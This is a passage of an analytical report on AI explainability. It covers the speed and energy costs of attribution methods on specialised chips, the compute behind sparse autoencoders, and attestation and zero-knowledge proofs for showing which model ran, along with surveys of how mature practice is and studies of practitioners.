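| Single convolution, VGG19 | 550.7 s | 29 s | 15.2 s | 1.9 |
| Single convolution, ResNet50 | 1,456.1 s | 176 s | 36.8 s | 4.8 |
| Shapley values, VGG19 | 580.2 s | 77.1 s | 18.3 s | 4.2 |
| Shapley values, ResNet50 | 50.1 s | 11.6 s | 3.8 s | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 443.1 s | 17.2 s | 4.5 s | 3.8 |
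| Integrated gradients, ResNet50 | 17.3 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 2.0 |

The last column is calculated from the times, because some of the speed-ups printed in the paper don't match them. The abstract reports a 39-fold gain in speed and a 69-fold gain in energy efficiency over "existing acceleration techniques", but both figures are comparisons with the conventional processor. The energy figure also excludes the power drawn by the host computer. With that power included, the TPU did 33 times as much work per watt as the conventional processor and about 14 times as much as the GPU, by the same kind of average.

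The 2021 paper reported a much larger TPU lead over the GPU, 11-fold on VGG19 and 13.6-fold on ResNet50. The 2023 paper has identical TPU times but replaces the GTX 1080 with an RTX 2080 Ti, which removed most of the TPU's lead. All three chips date from the 2010s, so the results are weak evidence of how today's chips compare. The networks' accuracy also varied with the chip (ResNet50 scored 79% on the conventional processor and 87% on the TPU), so the chips were probably not used to explain identical models.

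The matrix form of the Shapley calculation still takes twice the work for each added feature, because it uses a list with 2ⁿ entries for n features. For 30 features, the list has over a billion entries.

### Saving power with inexact arithmetic

In *ApproXAI*, Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025) tried to make the same three methods use less energy so that they could run on small devices. They replaced exact multiplication circuits with ones that need less power but give slightly wrong products. The replacement circuits have up to 11 levels of precision, and an optimisation program picks the level.

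Inexact arithmetic reportedly uses almost half the power of exact arithmetic on every type of chip, but it is no faster. On the TPU, the single-convolution method took 15.7 seconds for one network with inexact arithmetic and 15.8 with exact arithmetic. The TPU power figure comes from simulated circuits in an old manufacturing process rather than from measurements of a TPU, and the GPU figure is an estimate, so the power saving is a prediction about chips that someone would have to build.

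The loss of accuracy is harder to determine. In one picture, integrated gradients highlighted the important features at precision level 1, suppressed them at level 2, highlighted unwanted ones at level 4 and recovered at level 6. The usual measure of signal quality barely changed across these levels, so an engineer relying on it would have missed the distortion. Even at the most precise level, the reported correlation with the expected result was only 0.025, which Siddique and colleagues call good.

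An example in both this paper and the 2021 TPU paper gives a more basic reason for caution. A network has flagged a program as malware, and the explanation assigns a weight to each clock cycle of the program's run. Both papers conclude that the second cycle mattered most, because that is when the program sets its mode of attack, but in both tables its weight is 0.215 and the fourth cycle's is 0.779. Either the tables contain a mistake or the explanation didn't identify the cycle that the papers say it did, and a faster chip would have produced the explanation sooner without correcting either problem.

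Speed matters most when an explanation has to keep up with events, as in a car or a malware detector. The lender has more time. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that an effect spread over ten features needs 20,000 runs, which would take the lender's small network 20 seconds at a millisecond each. Speed would matter more for the language model. If each memo takes ten seconds, 20,000 memos would take 56 hours on one machine but 33 minutes on 100, because the runs are independent.

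### What it costs to look inside a language model

Sparse autoencoders need far more hardware than attributions do. The best public figures come from Google DeepMind, where Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 autoencoders (over 2,000 counting variants with different sparsity) on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. This took more than 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

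Storage was also a problem, because an autoencoder trains on the model's activations. At one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, each token produces about 3,600 four-byte numbers, or roughly 115 terabytes over 8 billion training tokens. The researchers wanted activations from three points in every layer of two models, which, with some extra data, came to about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). Keeping them on disk for weeks was still at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them by rerunning the model.

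The next version covers the five Gemma 3 models, which have about 44 billion parameters in total. To build it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 terabytes of data and trained tools with over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the models they are used to study.

Cross-layer transcoders need more computation and memory because they connect each layer to every later one, so the number of connected pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairs (counting each layer with itself) and a 40-layer model has 820. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by skipping inactive features and spread the parameters over many chips. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model size, they also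 trained a less demanding tool that covers four selected layers.

These costs keep most universities from building such tools, though they can download the finished ones. For the largest companies, hardware is probably not the main obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality, a problem that more chips can't solve.

### Proving which model ran

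A regulator who suspects the postcode effect could rerun the lender's network on altered files. But the lender might hand over a cleaner model for the test and go on using the old one. Hardware can help with this problem through trusted execution, in which a processor runs a program in protected memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can then produce an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what it is running:

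1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. The chip loads the scoring program and the network's weights into protected memory and computes a fingerprint of them, a short number that would change if a single weight did.
3. The regulator sends a random number that nobody has used before, so that the lender can't replay an old answer.
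4. The chip signs a message containing the fingerprint and the random number.
5. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model under review.
6. The regulator sends test files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, so the scores must come from that program.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues apply this to safety tests of language models. A developer doesn't want the auditor to copy its weights, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so the developer can't train its next model on them. Both load their material into protected memory, and the attestation ties the score to a particular model and test. The researchers built a working prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

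Suppose the refused applicant's score and letter both came with an attestation. She would know that the approved network had scored her at 0.40 and that the approved explanation software had written the letter about debts. But the network would still be using her postcode, and the letter would still be wrong. An attestation identifies the model but doesn't show why it gave an answer, whether it is safe to use, or whether the lender entered her income correctly. The fingerprint also changes whenever the lender retrains the network, so each new version needs a new audit.

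Hardware could make better explanations easier to believe. A lender could have the chip rerun a loan applicant's file with a different postcode and sign both scores. The applicant could then trust the comparison without seeing the model, which would partly reconcile the European court's ruling with trade secrets.

The guarantee depends on the security of the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers by tapping the memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a false fingerprint. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company under audit has if it runs its own servers.

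### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the manufacturer. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each decision, it computes a proof that those weights produce this score from this applicant's file. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and if the cryptography is sound, the lender can't fake it even on its own hardware.

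The drawback is speed. Haochen Sun and colleagues' *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes on a GPU to produce a proof for one complete pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model. If an ordinary pass takes a third of a second, the proof takes about 2,700 times as long. By contrast, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in the same year that trusted execution on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Newer proof systems may be faster than *zkLLM*, but they would have to be enormously faster to match that.

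The difference matters less for the lender's original network, because the computation needed for a proof grows with the number of calculations in the model, and a small scoring model needs very few. A regulator could reasonably ask for proofs for small models like this and accept attestation for large language models. Both methods establish that a particular model gave a particular answer.

### Chips for readable models

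Some engineers build hardware for models that are simple to begin with. A Tsetlin machine, which the Norwegian computer scientist Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learns rules such as "if income is above 30,000 and debts are not above 10,000, vote to approve". Each rule casts a vote for or against an answer, and the machine adds up the votes. During training, feedback raises or lowers a small counter for every possible condition in every rule, and a rule includes a condition only while that condition's counter is high enough.

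These rules suit simple chips because checking them takes only logic and counting, whereas a neural network needs many multiplications. In 2025, Svein Anders Tunheim and colleagues described a finished chip that uses 128 rules to classify small black-and-white images. It used 8.6 billionths of a joule per image and classified about 60,000 images per second. It was right on 97.4% of handwritten digits but only 84.5% of clothing pictures, on which even small neural networks usually exceed 90%.

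These measurements come from a real chip, which makes them better evidence than results from simulated circuits. Literal Labs, a British company that sells models of this kind, also advertises large savings in time and energy over neural networks, but such comparisons depend heavily on which networks the seller picks. Neither the measurements nor the advertised savings show that people understand the models. A person can read one rule about income and debts, but 128 rules about patches of pixels, each with its own votes for ten answers, are much harder to follow. The lender has little use for such a chip, since any computer can run a scorecard.

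The chips make more sense in sensors and other small devices, where power is scarce and explaining a neural network takes a lot of computation. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to classify a picture, integrated gradients with 50 steps needs at least a second, plus memory for the gradients. *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*, by Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues, reports only a limited number of studies on explanation in such devices, mostly tied to one application such as driving or preventive healthcare. It describes a field without mature methods or agreed benchmarks, so a manufacturer has no standard way to compare explanation methods on its device. If nobody needs the explanation immediately, the camera can save the picture, and a larger computer with an exact copy of the camera's model can explain the decision later.

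## How do practitioners judge the field's maturity?

A practice or method is mature when people can depend on it in everyday use. Practitioners also call organisations mature, and either can be mature without the other. If the lender writes an AI policy, appoints a manager to enforce it and trains its loan officers, it becomes a more mature organisation. But its explanations are no better if it still tells applicants they were refused because of their debts when the real cause was their postcode. A small credit union with no AI policy might score applicants on a one-page scorecard and give every one of them the right reasons.

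### Four levels of organisational maturity

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey survey business leaders about responsible AI as a whole, not just explainability. McKinsey uses the answers to place organisations on a four-level scale. The middle column follows Stanford HAI's description of each level, and the last column gives a hypothetical example at the lender.

| Level | Responsible AI practices | At the lender |
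| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The organisation has developed basic practices | Managers have written rules for checking the scoring model |
| 2 | It is integrating them into its work | Some teams follow the rules |
| 3 | All the necessary practices are in place | Every model goes through the checks before use |
| 4 | Comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational | Staff look for new problems before customers complain |

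McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Their average maturity score was 2.3, up from 2.0 in the previous survey, so the typical organisation is still working its practices into daily business. Only about a third reached level 3 in strategy, governance or controlling AI agents. McKinsey dates the two surveys 2025 and 2026, but Stanford HAI labels the same responses 2024 and 2025, so someone reading both could think the average rose twice.

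The two averages aren't strictly comparable. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier sample as more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, scored on four dimensions. The later survey added a fifth, for AI agents. Organisations scored poorly on it, which probably held the average down. But McKinsey doesn't report surveying the same organisations twice, so a different mix of companies could account for some of the rise.

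The regional figures are another reason for caution. McKinsey reported an average of 2.4 for the United States in the earlier survey, but Stanford HAI's chart shows 2.1 for North America in the same period. This 0.3-point difference is as large as the worldwide improvement. Either the region's other respondents scored very low, or the two organisations calculated their averages differently.

Some of the improvement is real, in that the share of companies with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. But among companies that had experienced an AI incident, the share that rated their own response as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. Only 8% of organisations reported incidents, or about 40 in the later survey, so the size of this fall is very uncertain. The fall may also mean that companies judge themselves more harshly as they learn more, which would affect their maturity scores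 too.

McKinsey also found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI had average maturity scores of as much as 2.6, against 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly accountable. Appointing a responsible manager may well help, but it probably raises the score even if nothing else improves, because governance is one of the score's five dimensions.

### Risks that companies recognise and act on

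The survey question closest to explainability is about risks. Respondents marked which risks they considered relevant and which their organisation was actively mitigating. These are some of the results from Stanford HAI's chart, with McKinsey's dates. The last column is the 2026 mitigation figure divided by the 2026 relevance figure.

| Risk | Relevant, 2025 → 2026 | Actively mitigated, 2025 → 2026 | Mitigated as a share of relevant, 2026 |
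| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | 60% → 74% | 55% → 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% → 72% | 53% → 61% | 85% |
| Personal privacy | 60% → 54% | 46% → 44% | 81% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% → 30% | 29% → 22% | 73% |
| Explainability | 40% → 36% | 26% → 23% | 64% |

Among the risks that at least a quarter of respondents considered relevant, explainability had the lowest share in the last column. McKinsey's summary singles out intellectual property and personal privacy for their especially large gaps between awareness and action. In the chart those gaps are 11 and 10 points, smaller than the 13 points for explainability. (The largest, 15 points, is for unintended actions by AI systems.)

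The explainability figures fell by only three or four points, which doesn't show that companies stopped caring. Even if both surveys had drawn random samples, chance alone could move these percentages by about five points. The rise in concern about inaccuracy is much too large to dismiss as chance. The chart therefore supports the conclusion that companies became much more worried about wrong answers but not about unexplained ones, as their incentives would lead one to expect.

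"Actively mitigated" is also vague. A bank that bought a SHAP dashboard and a bank that checks its letters by rerunning the model could both claim it.

When asked what stood in the way of responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% budgets or other resources, 41% regulatory uncertainty and 38% technical limitations. They could name more than one. The last figure may understate the technical problems, because the question covered all of responsible AI, and many of its tasks, such as keeping records of training data, need no scientific advance. A manager who has never checked an explanation against the model also can't know that the tool is at fault. The share naming technical limitations rose from 32% to 38%, the second-largest increase after knowledge gaps, as one would expect if companies were discovering the limits of their tools by using them.

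### Trust ahead of practice

The software company SAS and the research firm IDC surveyed 2,375 managers and IT professionals worldwide for SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025). They found that 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, but only 40% had invested in making their systems demonstrably trustworthy through governance, explainability and ethical safeguards. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 38% claimed to trust AI fully without having made that investment.

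Elsewhere, however, SAS defines the 40% differently, as the share of organisations with an "advanced" or higher level of trustworthiness. An organisation can spend a lot and remain at a low level, or reach a high level while spending little. SAS's index of trustworthiness also combines explainability with data governance, compliance and risk management, so an organisation could score well while giving poor explanations.

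The headline figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If 78% trust AI fully and 40% have advanced practices, at least 18% must have both. Yet SAS puts only 11% of banks in its ideal group, which combines high trust with strong practices, and calls that the largest share. The groups must therefore have stricter cut-offs than the headline figures. SAS finds a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness in 46% of organisations, but that figure covers both those that trust good systems too little and those that trust bad ones too much.

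A manager who says she trusts "AI" may also have no particular system in mind. The results of such surveys depend heavily on wording. In SAS's survey, 57% of respondents expressed concern about the transparency and explainability of generative AI, while in McKinsey's, 36% called explainability a relevant risk.

Most of McKinsey's and SAS's figures depend on what organisations report about themselves. McKinsey's later survey went to people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. Some of them were in effect rating their own work, and might have been generous because it was theirs or strict because they knew its faults. Neither company says it drew a random sample of organisations, and McKinsey's results exclude China. An outsider could learn more about explanations by picking 50 applicants refused by one bank and asking for proof that each was given the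 right reason.

The sponsors also have a commercial interest in their findings. SAS sells AI software, McKinsey sells advice, and both conclude that spending on responsible AI pays off. McKinsey reports that organisations investing $25 million or more have higher maturity and are far more likely to profit substantially from AI. But usually only very large companies can spend that much. Stanford HAI found that 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend that amount, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. The extra profit could therefore come from the companies' size. A sponsor's commercial interest is a good reason to give little weight to advice that favours its products, though its percentages can still be accurate.

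### What engineers find difficult

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people who build or oversee machine-learning systems at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten described trouble communicating with non-technical people, seven complained that there was no standard approach, and six mentioned difficulty understanding the black box itself.

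The communication problem comes partly from the methods. Data scientists could use LIME or SHAP for lawyers and technical colleagues, but they had no standard method for end users. Habiba and colleagues list eight of the 14 interviewees as having no standard practice, although two of those eight mentioned SHAP elsewhere in their interviews. One interviewee said he often had to build something himself because no ready-made tool did what he needed. The lender's engineer is in the same position, since the software gives her a chart of numbers and she has to work out for herself how to turn it into a letter.

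One safety expert suggested giving users measures of performance and robustness that they could understand, because he thought a system's inner workings would overwhelm them. His suggestion is close to the view that testing can replace explanation.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners about transparency, fairness, security and privacy, 23 by questionnaire and 11 by interview. Half reported that they did not fix such a problem after finding it, 12 that they fixed it directly, and five that they left it to a third party.

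Twelve people explained why they had not fixed a problem. Seven cited the time a fix would take, and six expected it to make the system perform worse. None said that nobody had known how to fix it. This supports the view that incentives and resources hold companies back, at least on trustworthiness as a whole. It is weaker evidence about explainability, because an engineer can know how to rebalance a dataset without knowing how to find the true reasons for a neural network's output.

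When asked which tools would help prevent such problems, participants gave the highest rating to one that would explain a finished model. Baldassarre and colleagues find this surprising because they regard existing tools such as SHAP and LIME as mature. They suggest that practitioners either don't know these tools or find them unsuitable, but they don't establish which. They also list post-hoc explanation among the most common strategies in one part of the paper but describe its use as infrequent in another.

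Both studies recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, so they can identify difficulties but can't estimate how common these are across the industry. Baldassarre and colleagues' participants averaged only two years of experience in AI, so their answers may describe the problems of newcomers more than those of a specialist team at a large bank.

### Finding a planted fault

Practitioners can also be wrong about whether a method helps them. Three online surveys in Weber's *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) show how much such mistakes can matter.

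In the first, 96 people answered questions about nine AI applications, such as navigation and predictive policing, and another 116 answered questions about those applications and five ordinary programs, such as email. About half the participants were students. Those with a computer science background wanted explanations of ordinary software less than other people did, but wanted explanations of AI systems about as much.

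In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals saw worked examples of LIME and SHAP. Roughly half found the methods helpful, while the rest saw no immediate benefit. Two-thirds saw no benefit for judging how far to trust a system. Participants with several years of data science experience were more confident about interpreting the output.

The third survey tested what people could do with the methods. Weber damaged a standard dataset of California house prices in two ways. He replaced the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above $200,000, and he swapped the labels of the longitude and number of households columns. After the swap, latitude still looked very important to the price while "longitude" looked almost irrelevant, which makes little sense for a location. He gave 21 participants, 14 of them computer science students, explanations from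 SHAP or LIME and asked whether they could detect anything wrong with the data or the model.

Two participants found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. Yet participants generally felt they understood the model, had confidence in it and found the explanations plausible, so a satisfaction survey would have made both methods look successful.

The participants were few and inexperienced, and Weber did not use the tools as part of a full debugging system. The study also had no group working without explanations, so the result can't show whether SHAP and LIME helped a little, had no effect or hindered the participants. It is still evidence against assuming that an explanation will make a fault obvious. Weber suspects that experienced developers use these methods mainly to confirm what they already think is wrong.

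### Interpretability research at Barclays

In September 2026 the trade publication Risk.net published *Beyond the black box*, a technical paper by two quantitative analysts at Barclays (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). They present mechanistic interpretability as a way to identify and locate changes in the computations of language models used in finance. A month later, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduced the technique as the two analysts' method for monitoring AI.

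A bank could use such a method when a supplier updates a model. The new version might give more weight to postcodes while writing memos that look much like the old ones, and the bank could detect this from a change in the model's activations. The method would only be worth the trouble if it caught changes that the bank would miss by running old applications through both versions and comparing the recommendations.

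Risk.net's descriptions of the paper and the podcast give no sign that Barclays has deployed the method on a live system, so the work is safest treated as a proposal by the bank's researchers. Evidence of dependable use would include which system was monitored, how many warnings the method produced and what share of them were right. The work does show that interest in mechanistic interpretability has spread beyond the companies that develop large models.

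### Rating a method

Baldassarre and colleagues call SHAP and LIME mature without using a scale of maturity. Engineers in other fields often use technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s. The scale now runs from 1, where researchers have observed only a basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has succeeded on real missions. Each level requires a test closer to real use than the one before.

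A maturity rating makes sense only for a particular use. SHAP is already in everyday use as a program for dividing a model's score among its inputs, and would rate very high for that. That rating would not show whether SHAP can supply the right reasons for a refusal letter. The table adapts NASA's technology readiness levels to that second use and to the use of sparse autoencoders to help an auditor find unknown faults in a language model.

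| Level | Evidence required | SHAP for refusal letters | Sparse autoencoders for audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | A basic principle and a proposed use | The Shapley formula and a rule for turning shares into reasons | The theory of superposition and a plan for reading features |
| 3 | Experiments in which the critical function works | Right reasons on a scorecard with known points | A feature that reveals a fault nobody had suspected |
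| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | Right reasons for neural networks with known rules | More planted faults found than with simpler tools |
| 5–6 | Parts, then a prototype, that work in realistic conditions | Right reasons on a lender's own model and past applicants, in letters that people understand | More faults found in full-size commercial models by professional auditors |
| 7 | A prototype that works in real operation | Independent checks on a sample of live letters | Audits before real releases, with other evidence confirming the faults |
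| 8–9 | A finished system that passes its tests, then succeeds in regular use | A low error rate over years of retraining | A long record of faults found, missed and wrongly reported |

McKinsey, SAS and the studies of practitioners don't rate individual methods on such a scale. A cautious rating, based on scientific tests, would be 3 for both uses. SHAP reproduces the points on a scorecard, but on networks it has done badly at the related task of predicting which changes would help. A sparse autoencoder exposed the question-mark flaw in Google DeepMind's data, but autoencoders have not reliably beaten simpler tools at finding planted rules. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, especially for SHAP, because the tests on networks didn't cover exactly the question a refusal letter has to answer.

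The scale works less well for explanations than for rocket parts, because a part's failure in flight is obvious, while a wrong explanation looks the same as a right one. A lender could include SHAP explanations in every letter for ten years, receive few complaints and call the method proven in operation, even though it had never passed a level 4 test. Years of use therefore count towards a high rating only if somebody has been checking the explanations.

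That check would take little work for a small scoring model. The lender would first have to decide what its letters should explain. Suppose each letter should include the one fact that would raise the applicant's score most if it were changed to the typical value for approved applicants. Staff could pick 59 letters at random, rerun the model for each applicant and check whether the letter included the right fact. If all 59 did, the lender could be about 95% confident that at least 95% of its letters were right, until it retrained the model or its applicants changed.

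Sparse autoencoders would need a much larger test. Suppose auditors find half of all planted faults without autoencoders and 60% with them. Researchers would need about 385 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Few organisations could pay human experts for 770 audits, so researchers would probably have to use AI investigators and then check on fewer models that people get similar results.
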